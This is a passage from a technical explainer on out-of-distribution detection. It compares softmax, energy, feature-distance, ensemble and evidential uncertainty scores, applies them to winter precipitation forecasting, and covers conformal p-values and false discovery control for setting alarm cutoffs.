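The 2016 baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel takes the largest of these, the maximum softmax probability, and treats a low value as a sign of novelty. The maximum logit score skips the softmax step and uses the largest *f*ₖ(*x*) directly. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy,

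$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)},$$

which is high when all the logits are low. High energy means novel.

Suppose a network sorts photographs into airplanes, cats and trucks. Photograph A shows a truck parked in front of an airplane, and photograph B shows a dog. With invented logits, the scores come out as follows:

| | Airplane | Cat | Truck | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
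| A: truck and airplane | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0.731 | 8 | −8.31 |
| B: dog | −1 | 3 | −1 | 0.965 | 3 | −3.04 |

The softmax score ranks picture A as more unusual because two classes split most of the probability. The energy score ranks B as more unusual because no class has a high logit. The energy score is right here, and the maximum logit gives the same ranking.

The two scores disagree because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Taking logarithms gives

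$$\log \max_k p_k(x) = \max_k f_k(x) + E(x).$$

A familiar input tends to have a high maximum logit and a low energy, so the two terms on the right partly cancel. Liu and colleagues give an example from a network trained to classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network gave one CIFAR-10 image a maximum probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

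Across six collections of unfamiliar images, switching from softmax to energy cut the average FPR95 (the miss rate when the cutoff accepts 95% of familiar inputs) from 51.0% to 33.0%. On texture images, however, the FPR95 improved only from 59.3% to 52.8%, and the AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.852.

The energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which the usual training loss does not fix. For example, adding 6 to all three of the dog's logits changes neither its probabilities nor the loss, but it lowers the energy to −9.04, which makes the dog look more familiar than photograph A. This casts doubt on Liu and colleagues' further argument that energy, unlike the softmax score, is aligned with the density of the training data. Familiar inputs do tend to get lower energies in practice, but as a by-product of training.

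ODIN, the 2017 detector, sits between the two approaches. It divides the logits by a large number *T*, the temperature, before the softmax step. The maximum probability is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + \frac{\max_k f_k(x) - \bar{f}(x)}{T}\right),$$

where *f̄* is the average logit. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) credits follow-up studies with finding that this step, which brings the score back toward the raw logits, was the key to ODIN's success, and traces the maximum logit score to that finding. In the example above, the largest logit exceeds the average by 2.67 for both photographs, so the temperature step alone would hardly separate them.

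### Scores from the features

The features of an input, written φ(*x*), are the values in the network's last layer before the logits. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. If a network has 512 features and three classes, the features can change in at least 509 independent directions without changing any logit. Output-based scores can't detect such changes, which is a good reason to look at the features directly.

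The most common feature-based score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. The detector computes the mean feature vector μ*c* of each class and a covariance matrix Σ of the features around those means. The score is

$$s(x) = \min_c \; (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c).$$

Nearest-neighbor detectors can use features too, with no assumption about the shape of the classes. The score is the distance to the *k*th closest training example *x*₍ₖ₎:

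$$s(x) = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_{(k)}) \rVert.$$

Detectors that read the model's features use the same formulas as detectors that work on raw inputs, but features are fewer than pixels and reflect more of what a picture shows. Two photographs of the same truck in different light can differ in every pixel and still have similar features.

Neither outputs nor features are consistently better. The code repository *energy ood* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists average FPR95 values for one type of network trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes:

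| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 51.0% | 80.4% |
| ODIN | 35.7% | 74.6% |
| Energy | 33.0% | 73.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.1% | 54.6% |

With ten classes, energy did slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance. With 100 classes, energy missed almost three quarters of the unfamiliar images, while the Mahalanobis distance missed just over half.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

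Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data, and more data would reduce it. It seems a natural signal of novelty because it should be largest where the training data is sparsest. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, so more data would not reduce it.

A deep ensemble estimates both. It consists of several networks of the same design, each trained from a different random start. Where the training data are plentiful, the networks should learn nearly the same answer. Elsewhere nothing forces them to agree. The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy, *H*[*p*] = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ, which is zero when one class has all the probability. For *M* networks with predictions *p*₁, …, *p*ₘ and average prediction *p̄*,

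$$\underbrace{H[\bar{p}]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H[p_m]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The epistemic part *I* is whatever remains after subtracting the average entropy of the individual networks from the entropy of their average.

If each of ten networks predicting the type of winter precipitation assigns 50% to freezing rain and 50% to ice pellets, the total entropy is 0.693, all of it aleatoric. If five networks assign 100% to freezing rain and the other five assign 100% to ice pellets, the average prediction and total entropy are the same, but all of the entropy is epistemic, so a detector based on *I* flags only this second case.

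A model's uncertainty helps identify novel inputs, but imperfectly. In a demonstration in his lecture notes, Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. He estimated its uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which resembles an ensemble but takes less computation. It repeats each prediction with random parts of the network switched off. The uncertainty was very low for some pictures of clothing and high for some digits.

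Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared an ensemble with a single network on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. For pictures very different from ImageNet, the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty reached an AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.779 for the single network. For new categories that resemble the familiar ones, the ensemble reached 0.783 and the single network 0.777, so training and running several networks barely improved detection.

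### Evidential networks and winter precipitation

An evidential network tries to get the same information from one network. Instead of probabilities, it outputs an amount of evidence *e*ₖ ≥ 0 for each class. Adding 1 to each amount gives αₖ, and the probabilities and the epistemic uncertainty *u* follow from the total:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

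The αₖ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes a range of possible probabilities instead of a single set. With four precipitation types, some invented evidence gives:

| Evidence for rain, snow, freezing rain, ice pellets | Probabilities | *u* |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 48, 48 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.04 |
| 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.00 |

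In the first row, the network has plenty of evidence, split about evenly between two types, while in the last row it has none. Some researchers call this lack of evidence vacuity and use it as an uncertainty score, as in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026).

The evidence comes from training, so what *u* means depends on the loss. For one example, with *y*ₖ equal to 1 for the observed class and 0 for the others, the loss is

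$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(y_k - p_k)^2 + \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{S+1}\right] + \eta \, \text{KL}\big(\text{Dir}(\tilde{\alpha}) \,\|\, \text{Dir}(1)\big).$$

The squared term rewards accurate probabilities. The fraction shrinks as *S* grows, so it rewards having more evidence. The last term, whose weight η increases during training, penalizes evidence for wrong classes (α̃ is α without the evidence for the right class). If the network cannot classify some kind of input reliably, some of its evidence for those inputs will always support wrong classes, and the penalty lowers the total. Low evidence can therefore indicate a familiar but difficult input as well as a novel one. The loss is computed only on training inputs, so it does not require low evidence for unfamiliar ones.

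Schreck, Gagne and colleagues (2023), in *Evidential Deep Learning*, applied the method to weather by predicting whether winter precipitation falls as rain, snow, freezing rain or ice pellets. The last two differ only slightly, because both start as snow that melts in a warm layer of air. Ice pellets refreeze on the way down, while freezing rain freezes when it touches the ground.

The observations came from mPING, an app through which members of the public report the precipitation they see. Schreck and colleagues matched each report with a vertical profile of temperature, dew point and wind from the Rapid Refresh, an American physics-based weather model. The evidential network was about as accurate as an ordinary one. They also compared its uncertainty with that of several kinds of ensemble, including one with 100 dropout predictions. Forecasts of rain and snow improved steadily as they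 discarded more of the most uncertain cases, and the single evidential network did about as well on this test as the ensemble.

Its uncertainty was highest at the boundaries between types and along the freezing line. On a map for 17 December 2016, *u* reached 1 in a small area between northern Georgia and southern Kentucky, meaning the network had no evidence for any type. But that date falls within the years the training data came from. The air there may have been unusual, or just hard to classify.

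In *Winter Precipitation Type Diagnosis and Uncertainty Quantification*, Becker, Gagne and colleagues (2025) describe the model's current form. It has four hidden layers of 200 units each and takes 84 inputs: temperature, dew point and two wind components at 21 heights, from the ground to 5 kilometers. They cleaned the data more strictly than before, for example by dropping reports of freezing rain or ice pellets unless the temperature profile crossed the freezing point at least twice. Snow needs those two crossings to melt and then meet freezing air again. They also left out June to September. These steps reduced about 2.55 million matched samples to 1.5 million, of which only 2% were freezing rain and 2% ice pellets. They trained the network on data from before June 2020 and tested it on the next two years.

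Becker and colleagues compared the 5% of cases with the lowest *u* with the 5% with the highest, for both freezing rain and ice pellets. The low-*u* profiles were clear examples of each type, while the high-*u* profiles for the two types were almost identical. Yet they interpret high *u* as a sign that the network has seen few similar profiles and is extrapolating beyond its training data. High *u* could indicate both ambiguity and novelty if ambiguous profiles are also scarce, as they suggest, but the penalty on wrong evidence would give ambiguous profiles high *u* even if they were common.

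For individual cases of this kind, *u* added nothing to what the probabilities already showed. The formulas make that less surprising. Since no class can have more than the whole of the evidence,

$$\max_k p_k \le 1 - \frac{K-1}{K}\,u,$$

so with four types and *u* = 0.8, no probability can exceed 0.4. A high *u* always comes with fairly even probabilities, and a confident forecast can never have a high *u*. The probabilities themselves were informative. When the model predicted ice pellets but freezing rain fell, freezing rain was the second most likely type 77% of the time, with a median probability of 0.28.

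Neither study tested the precipitation network on inputs known to lie outside its training range. Becker and colleagues built an interactive viewer in which a forecaster can drag a temperature profile into any shape and see how *u* changes. They recommend it for exploring unfamiliar inputs but report no systematic results from it. The summer profiles they excluded would have made an easy first test. So far, the evidence supports *u* as a measure of difficulty in familiar winter weather, but only theory supports its use as a novelty detector.

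Tests on images give some reason for doubt. In the ImageNet comparison by Hofman and colleagues, an evidential network scored 0.743 on the very different pictures, below the ordinary single network's 0.779. The training rule may partly explain this. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that changing how the evidence is regularized raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 0.633 to 0.882 in networks given five examples per CIFAR-100 class. However, that test used 1 minus the largest class probability as its score, so the result gives little evidence about *u*.

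Most AI weather models predict quantities such as temperature instead of classes, and they have no softmax probabilities or class evidence to read. Ensembles and feature distances still work there, and there is an evidential version for numerical predictions. It outputs a distribution over possible means and variances, with

$$\text{epistemic variance} = \frac{\text{aleatoric variance}}{\nu},$$

where ν acts like a count of supporting observations. Schreck and colleagues tried it on heat and momentum exchange between the ground and the air. Its calibration depended heavily on one training setting, whose best value differed between the predicted quantities, and even a tuned model occasionally produced unrealistic uncertainties.

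### The objection that these scores measure something else

Li and colleagues argue that better scoring formulas will not fix detectors of this kind. Output-based scores measure a network's uncertainty about which known class an input belongs to, and feature-based scores measure how unusual the input's features are. Neither measures the probability that the input came from a different distribution, and training a network only on known classes does not require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else.

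In one experiment, a network trained to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy was then shown dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because separating cats from vehicles did not require features that distinguish cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In a similar test, a small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with the same confidence as real trucks.

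Output-based scores can also flag familiar inputs as novel. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several categories, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to choose, as with the truck in front of the airplane. When Li and colleagues tested how well output-based scores could distinguish only these photographs from images from new categories, the scores reached an AUROC of only about 0.6.

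Such errors are common in large networks too. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers on three collections of unfamiliar images. On average, the maximum softmax probability missed 66.5% of these images (FPR95), and the maximum logit, the energy and the entropy each missed more than 60%. Detection of striped patterns was close to chance.

They also found high miss rates in language, using a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Output-based scores had an FPR95 of at least 95% on sentence pairs based on image captions and of 83% to 88% on pairs adapted from a question-answering task. Missing the caption pairs matters less, because they have the same three possible answers as the training pairs. They are a case of covariate shift, and the model may well answer them correctly.

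Li and colleagues tested whether features contain enough information to do better by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with access to the unfamiliar images during training, which no real detector has, the classifier could not fully separate the two groups on the harder collections. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible, though a more flexible classifier might have reduced it.

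A larger part of the problem was that most features were irrelevant. The Mahalanobis distance gives extra weight to directions in which the features of familiar inputs hardly vary. If one direction has a standard deviation of 0.1 and another has 1, a shift of 0.5 in the first adds 25 to the score, while a shift of 3 in the second adds 9. A small shift in an irrelevant direction can therefore hide a larger shift that matters. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that best separated a given set of unfamiliar images from familiar ones, the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to choose those directions, and the best directions for one set made detection worse on others.

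One argument against ensembles and Bayesian methods, which keep a probability distribution over the network's weights, is that their epistemic uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate and the range of plausible weights narrows. With unlimited data this uncertainty would vanish, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Li and colleagues showed the effect by fitting a Bayesian final layer to fixed features for airplanes, dogs and trucks. Its detection performance fell as the training data grew, approaching that of an ordinary network with one set of weights.

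The experiment fits the argument well, but its design may favor that result. It trains only a final layer on fixed features, and that layer has so few weights that enough familiar data determine its predictions everywhere. Large networks trained from different starting weights have to agree only on inputs that the training distribution can produce, and could continue to disagree on others. The ensemble trained on ImageNet still had some advantage over a single network, although the advantage nearly disappeared for new categories similar to the training categories.

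### Training on outliers

If networks do not learn what makes an input unfamiliar, a developer can try to teach them. Outlier exposure adds a second collection of images to the training data and teaches the network to spread its probability evenly over all classes for those images:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + w \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\ell(f(x'), \text{uniform})\big].$$

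Here ℓ is the usual classification loss and *w* sets the weight of the outliers. Training with outliers can greatly improve detection on standard tests. Using a large, varied collection of small web images as outliers, Liu and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 8.5% on the CIFAR-10 tests, compared with 51.0% for the softmax score without outlier training. Their own method, which trains the model to keep the energy of familiar images below one level and that of outliers above another, reached 3.3%.

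The gains from outlier exposure depend on how closely the outliers used in training resemble the unfamiliar inputs the model later receives. Li and colleagues found that it improved detection on most datasets with new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look little like the photographs they used as outliers. They also trained a network with an explicit "unfamiliar" class, using keyboards and porcupines as the known classes and cups and skyscrapers as the outliers. It classified bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

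Training with outliers can also reduce accuracy. Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers, then tested them under covariate shift, on blurred or noisy images and on photographs of the same classes from other collections. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy on these images by more than 10 points, and it reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images too. Liu and colleagues had reported that energy training left accuracy on familiar images about the same, but they added outliers only in a short final stage, whereas Li and colleagues used them throughout. Unprecedented weather is a covariate shift too, so a weather model trained to be unsure of anything unusual could give up forecasts that would have been good.

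### Broader training and a different goal

Li and colleagues accept a partial reply to these objections, that networks trained on more varied data learn more varied features. On a difficult collection of new categories, the maximum logit missed 80.4% of images with ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, and 44.8% with a much larger network pretrained on internet-scale data. Some of the benefit of pretraining may arise because the pretraining data included the supposedly new categories. Among 54 networks that Li and colleagues compared, detection improved sharply in those whose pretraining data included them. That would help a user who meets the same categories in practice, but it shows little about inputs that are new to everyone.

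A flawed benchmark can also exaggerate the problem. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes one in which a class labeled as novel was in the training data. A detector scored 0.326 on it, worse than guessing, and 0.911 after the flaw was corrected. The paper still supports the main point of Li and colleagues, because it finds a similar gap between ordinary detectors and a classifier that has seen the unfamiliar data.

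The objection is also much weaker if the goal is to catch the model's errors, as Guérin and colleagues propose. Although a low softmax probability for the truck in front of the airplane is a false alarm for a novelty detector, it is a useful warning that the label may be wrong.

Hofman and colleagues tested the two goals separately. To measure how well each model detected its likely errors, they let it decline its most uncertain ImageNet cases and averaged its accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. The ordinary single network scored 0.927, close to the ensemble's 0.935 and above the evidential network's 0.907. A Bayesian approximation beat the single network at detecting very different pictures (0.821 against 0.779) but scored 0.916 on the rejection test. The rejection scores also depend on each model's overall accuracy, so they do not isolate the quality of its uncertainty estimates.

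That test used familiar images, just as the precipitation studies used familiar winter weather. Good results there show that a score can find errors among inputs like the training data, but not how many it would find among unfamiliar inputs. It would probably miss some, since a network confidently classified dogs as trucks.

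## Setting the cutoff and controlling false alarms

In-distribution data are enough to set a cutoff for a chosen false alarm rate, because that rate depends only on how in-distribution inputs score. The miss rate also depends on how novel inputs score, which nobody can measure without examples of them.

Suppose the scores of familiar inputs follow a standard normal distribution. A cutoff of 1.645 then flags 5% of them, whatever the novel inputs look like. If the scores of novel inputs follow the same distribution shifted up by 3, the detector misses 9% of the novel inputs. It misses 36% with a shift of 2 and 74% with a shift of 1. The familiar scores are identical in all three cases, so the miss rate can't be estimated from them alone. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) add in *Beyond Validity* that known anomalies may not resemble the ones a detector meets later. For example, testing a weather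 detector on past heatwaves measures its miss rate for similar events, but that rate may not apply to an unprecedented storm.

### The quantile rule

The simplest way to set a cutoff is to score the calibration set, sort the scores and choose the value that the desired share of them exceeds. With 1,000 calibration examples and a target of 5%, the cutoff is at about the 50th highest score. Training examples are unsuitable because the detector was fitted to them, so they look more familiar than new inputs. In a nearest-neighbor detector, for instance, every training example is at distance zero from itself.

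The rule works for any distribution of scores, whereas a rule that counts standard deviations from the median, like that of Raonić and colleagues, gives a known false alarm rate only when the shape of the distribution is known.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value expresses the same comparison as a probability. If the *n* calibration examples have scores *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ and higher scores mean more novel, the p-value of a new input *x* is

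$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

If 11 of 999 calibration examples score at least as high as the new input, its p-value is 12/1,000, or 0.012.

The derivation takes one step. Put the new score together with the *n* calibration scores, and assume that all *n* + 1 are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. A familiar input is then equally likely to have the highest score, the second highest, or any other rank. Its p-value equals *k*/(*n* + 1) when its score is the *k*th highest, so the chance of a p-value of *k*/(*n* + 1) or less is exactly *k*/(*n* + 1). Ties can only make p-values larger. For every *t* between 0 and 1,

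$$\Pr(p(x) \le t) \le t \quad \text{if } x \text{ is familiar}.$$

Flagging inputs with *p* ≤ 0.05 therefore gives a false alarm rate of at most 5%. With 999 calibration examples, this means flagging any input that scores above the 50th-highest calibration score. The extra 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself. Without it, an input that outscored the whole calibration set would get a p-value of zero, even though one familiar input in 1,000 scores that high.

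The false-alarm guarantee holds for any score, however bad. A detector that ignores its input and returns a random number still has valid p-values, but at a 5% cutoff it flags 5% of novel inputs and 5% of familiar ones. A p-value of 0.012 also doesn't mean there is a 1.2% chance that the input is familiar, since that chance depends on how common novel inputs are as well.

There is a subtler limit too. The guarantee averages over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn, but each user has only one. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, draw on an earlier result that gives the spread. If ℓ is (*n* + 1)α rounded down, the actual false alarm rate at a target of α follows a Beta(ℓ, *n* + 1 − ℓ) distribution. That implies:

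| Calibration examples | Target false alarm rate | Standard deviation of the actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 5% | 2.2 percentage points |
| 999 | 5% | 0.7 |
| 999 | 1% | 0.3 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.1 |

In the last row, the spread is as large as the target. The cutoff there is the highest calibration score, and the actual false alarm rate has a 14% chance of being more than double the target.

Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of users, such as 90%. The adjusted p-values are larger, which makes detection harder. With 1,000 calibration examples, one version raises a p-value from 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046.

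### Many inputs at once

Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when there are many inputs. Meteorologists have this problem when they test every location on a map for changes. *Controlling the proportion of falsely-rejected hypotheses*, a paper on climate statistics, discusses a search for 51-year trends at 3,024 locations in the Northern Hemisphere. Testing each location at the 5% level would produce about 151 apparent trends by chance. Wilks (2016), in *The Stippling Shows Statistically Significant Gridpoints*, complained that the field's dominant approach was still to test each grid point separately, without adjusting for the number of tests.

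The climate-statistics paper points to a procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995. It controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flags. (The false alarm rate is a share of the familiar inputs.) For *m* inputs and a target of α, the procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{\alpha k}{m},$$

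and flags the *k* inputs with the smallest p-values. Here are the five smallest of ten invented p-values, with a target of 10%:

| Rank *k* | p-value | Limit α*k*/*m* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.034 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.05 |

If the remaining five are larger still and above their limits, the procedure flags four inputs, including the third, even though it is above its limit. A cutoff of 0.039 would flag at most 10 × 0.039 = 0.39 familiar inputs on average, a little under 10% of the four flags.

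Conformal p-values complicate this because they all use the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain few high scores, every new input gets a smaller p-value than it should. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate below α times the share of familiar inputs in the batch, provided that the familiar inputs are independent of each other and of the calibration data.

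Some statistical methods become unreliable when all the p-values are computed from the same calibration set. One is Fisher's method, which combines many p-values into a single test of whether a whole batch is familiar. When the batch and the calibration set are both large and the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% wrongly rejects 20.5% of familiar batches.

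Controlling false discoveries does not ensure that a detector finds anything. Bates and colleagues tested one standard detector on seven datasets, with a target of 20% for the share of flagged inputs that were false alarms. The average share was between 2.5% and 20.2%, depending on the dataset. But the proportion of outliers the detector found ranged from 98% on space shuttle data to zero on a collection of object images. It found 68% on credit card fraud data and 1% on forest cover data.

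The target also applies only on average. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, object that a user cares about the share of flags that are false alarms in the current batch, and that changing the target after seeing the flags invalidates the guarantee. They provide an upper bound on this share that holds at every cutoff simultaneously with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

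The p-values of familiar inputs depend only on ranks, so their joint distribution is the same for every dataset and every score, and can be simulated with random numbers alone. Song and colleagues use this to simulate many batches and find a curve *G*(*t*) that, in 90% of them, stays above the share of familiar p-values below *t* at every *t*. If *R*(*t*) inputs have p-values of *t* or less, the false share is then at most *mG*(*t*)/*R*(*t*). For example, if the curve allows for 30 familiar inputs below a cutoff and the detector flags 120, at most a quarter of the flags are false. Because the curve covers every *t* at once, the user can try every cutoff before picking one.

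### The resolution limit

With *n* calibration examples, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), which is 0.001 for 999 examples. At a false discovery rate of 10% in a batch of 10,000 inputs, a single novel input would need a p-value of at most 0.1/10,000 = 0.00001 to be flagged on its own evidence. With 999 calibration examples it can't reach that threshold, even if its score is far above every score in the calibration set.

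The procedure can flag something only at a rank of at least

$$k_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{m}{\alpha(n+1)} \right\rceil,$$

which here is 100. On average, about ten of the 9,999 familiar inputs will also outscore the whole calibration set and tie with the novelty at 0.001. In the unlikely event that 99 of them did, the procedure would flag the novelty together with 99 false alarms. For the novelty to qualify alone, the user would need 99,999 calibration examples.

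The limit arises because ranks don't show how far apart the scores are. If the score were simply temperature, a day that beat the calibration record by 0.1°C would get the same p-value as one that beat it by 5°C, even though the raw scores clearly differ. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that methods based on a model of the data can be more powerful for strong but scarce signals, if the model is accurate. For record weather, such a method would rely on a curve extended beyond the range of the observations used to fit it.

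Hennhöfer and Preisach calculated how many novelties can be detected under this limit. With 1,000 calibration examples, 1,000 test inputs and a 10% target, a perfect score finds all the novelties if there are ten, but only 3.1% of them on average if there are five.

They also found that AUROC is a poor guide to performance under false discovery control. In a simulation with 50 novelties among 1,000 inputs, two scores both had an AUROC of 0.9, but one detected 49.5% of the novelties and the other 0.02%. AUROC averages over all possible cutoffs, while this procedure uses only the most extreme ones, which few novelties passed under the second score. AUROC was also misleading on real data, in batches of 100 with five anomalies. A detector with an AUROC of 0.970 on handwritten digits found 4% of the anomalies, while one with an AUROC of 0.867 on satellite data found 34%. Across 24 combinations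 of detector and dataset, the share of anomalies found had a rank correlation of 0.43 with AUROC and 0.92 with the share of anomalies scoring above the 99.5th percentile of familiar inputs.

In those tests, more calibration data helped only up to a point. With 100 calibration examples, no detector could find more than 2.6% of the anomalies on average. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 examples changed almost nothing. Using a better anomaly score for page-layout data, however, raised the share of anomalies found from 3% to 25%. The adjusted p-values of Bates and colleagues protected users whose calibration sets were unrepresentative by chance, but reduced the median share of anomalies found from 10% to under 1%.

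Batch size also affects whether an anomaly is flagged. In a simulation with one anomaly per batch, the procedure found it 74.5% of the time among 25 inputs and 44.7% of the time among 250, although the anomaly had the same score and p-value in both cases. A forecaster who tests a single region could therefore flag an event that a global test would miss. The guarantee holds only if the forecaster chooses the region before looking at the p-values.

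### When novelties are rare

Base rates cause trouble even for a detector with a precisely known false alarm rate. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is novel, and the detector catches 90% of novel inputs with a false alarm rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are novel and it flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 familiar ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 flags are right, or 1.8%. In general, if π is the share of inputs that are novel, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the false alarm rate,

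$$\Pr(\text{novel} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% leaves about 100 false alarms, and 47% of the flags are right if the detector still catches 90% of the novelties. That assumption is optimistic, because a stricter cutoff also misses more novelties. If the scores of familiar and novel inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 90% of novelties at a 5% false alarm rate catches only 43% at 0.1%, and 30% of its flags are right.

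The number of false alarms also depends on how often a detector runs. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) sets a false alarm rate of 0.1% for a monitor that receives data every ten seconds, or about one false alarm every three hours. At the same rate, a detector that checks one weather analysis every six hours would raise one about every 250 days. If it instead checked every step of a ten-day, 50-member ensemble forecast with six-hour steps, it would make 2,000 checks per forecast and raise two false alarms on average.

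### Correlated days, seasons and a warming climate

Weather states are not exchangeable. A thousand consecutive hourly states cover only six weeks and may include just a handful of distinct weather situations. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) gives the example of a forecast model calibrated on mild days, when its errors are small. If testing begins just after a rare heat spike, the next day is probably hot too, and the error is far larger than the calibration set suggests. A novelty detector calibrated on mild days could likewise flag a whole week of heat, even if such heat was common in the training data.

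A calibration set that spans many years reduces this problem, but false alarms still arrive in clusters. If one familiar but unusual day crosses the cutoff, the next day probably will too, so an average of 18 false alarms a year might mean three six-day episodes. False alarms also cluster in space, since one area of high pressure can push hundreds of neighboring grid points past the cutoff together. The proof by Bates and colleagues assumes that familiar inputs are independent, so it doesn't cover a map of these grid points.

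One alternative replaces p-values with e-values, which are nonnegative measures of evidence that average at most 1 for familiar inputs. Pournaderi (2026), in *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests*, notes that a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values controls false discoveries under any dependence between them. But the procedure needs strong evidence. At a 10% target, a lone novelty among 10,000 inputs would need an e-value of 100,000 to be flagged. Each e-value must also be valid individually, which still requires knowing how familiar inputs behave.

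Block-wise calibration handles dependence in time by treating a long stretch of weather as one example. A user could keep whole years out of training, record the highest novelty score in each, and compare the highest score in a new year with those. Years are much closer to exchangeable than hours, and a cutoff set this way controls the chance of any false alarm during a year. But the calibration sample is small. With 19 calibration years, the smallest possible p-value is 5%, and those years can't be used to train the prediction model.

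If winter scores vary more than summer ones, a single cutoff with a 5% false alarm rate over the year could flag 20% of familiar winter days and none in the other three seasons. Comparing each day only with calibration days from the same season restores the 5% rate in every season. *Towards Universal Representation-Based Process Control* (2026) reports a similar effect for stretches of time-series data of different lengths. A single cutoff missed the intended false alarm rate by an amount that depended on the length, and calibrating each length separately fixed this. But dividing 999 calibration examples among four seasons leaves about 250 in each, which raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.004, and dividing them by month raises it to 0.012.

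Localized p-values avoid hard divisions by giving more weight to calibration examples from similar conditions. The paper *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* uses the example of bicycle rentals, which peak around 8:00 and 18:00, so that whether a count is unusual depends on the hour. If *c* stands for conditions such as hour or season and *H* measures similarity, a first attempt is

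$$\tilde{p}(x) = \frac{H(c,c) + \sum_i H(c_i, c)\,\mathbf{1}\{s_i \ge s(x)\}}{H(c,c) + \sum_i H(c_i, c)}.$$

This weighted share does not satisfy the guarantee. To fix this, the method computes the same quantity for every calibration example, with the new input included in the comparison set, and then ranks the new input's value among the results. Weighting reduces the effective number of calibration examples, so the method also uses information from the other new inputs, correcting for the possibility that some of them are novel. The proof that the method controls false discoveries assumes that conditions have the same distribution in the calibration and test data. A calibration set from all seasons and a test set from July would violate this assumption, although the method tolerated some mismatch in experiments.

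Conditioning also changes what the flag means. A 25°C day in January may be unprecedented for the month, even though 25°C is ordinary in the training data as a whole. The prediction model's accuracy on that day depends on whether the combination of temperature and month matters, for example because the sun is lower and the ground is wetter than on any 25°C day in the training data.

Location and time can also indicate where novelties are likely. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, divide each p-value by a weight that is larger where other evidence points to novelties, such as near a cluster of low p-values. They pair every new input with a familiar "mirror" example that gets the same weight, and estimate the number of false flags from the number of mirrors that pass the cutoff. The estimate requires only that a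 familiar input be interchangeable with its mirror, a weaker condition than all inputs being interchangeable with one another. The estimated false share is still at least 1 divided by the number of flags, so with a 10% target the method flags either at least ten inputs or none.

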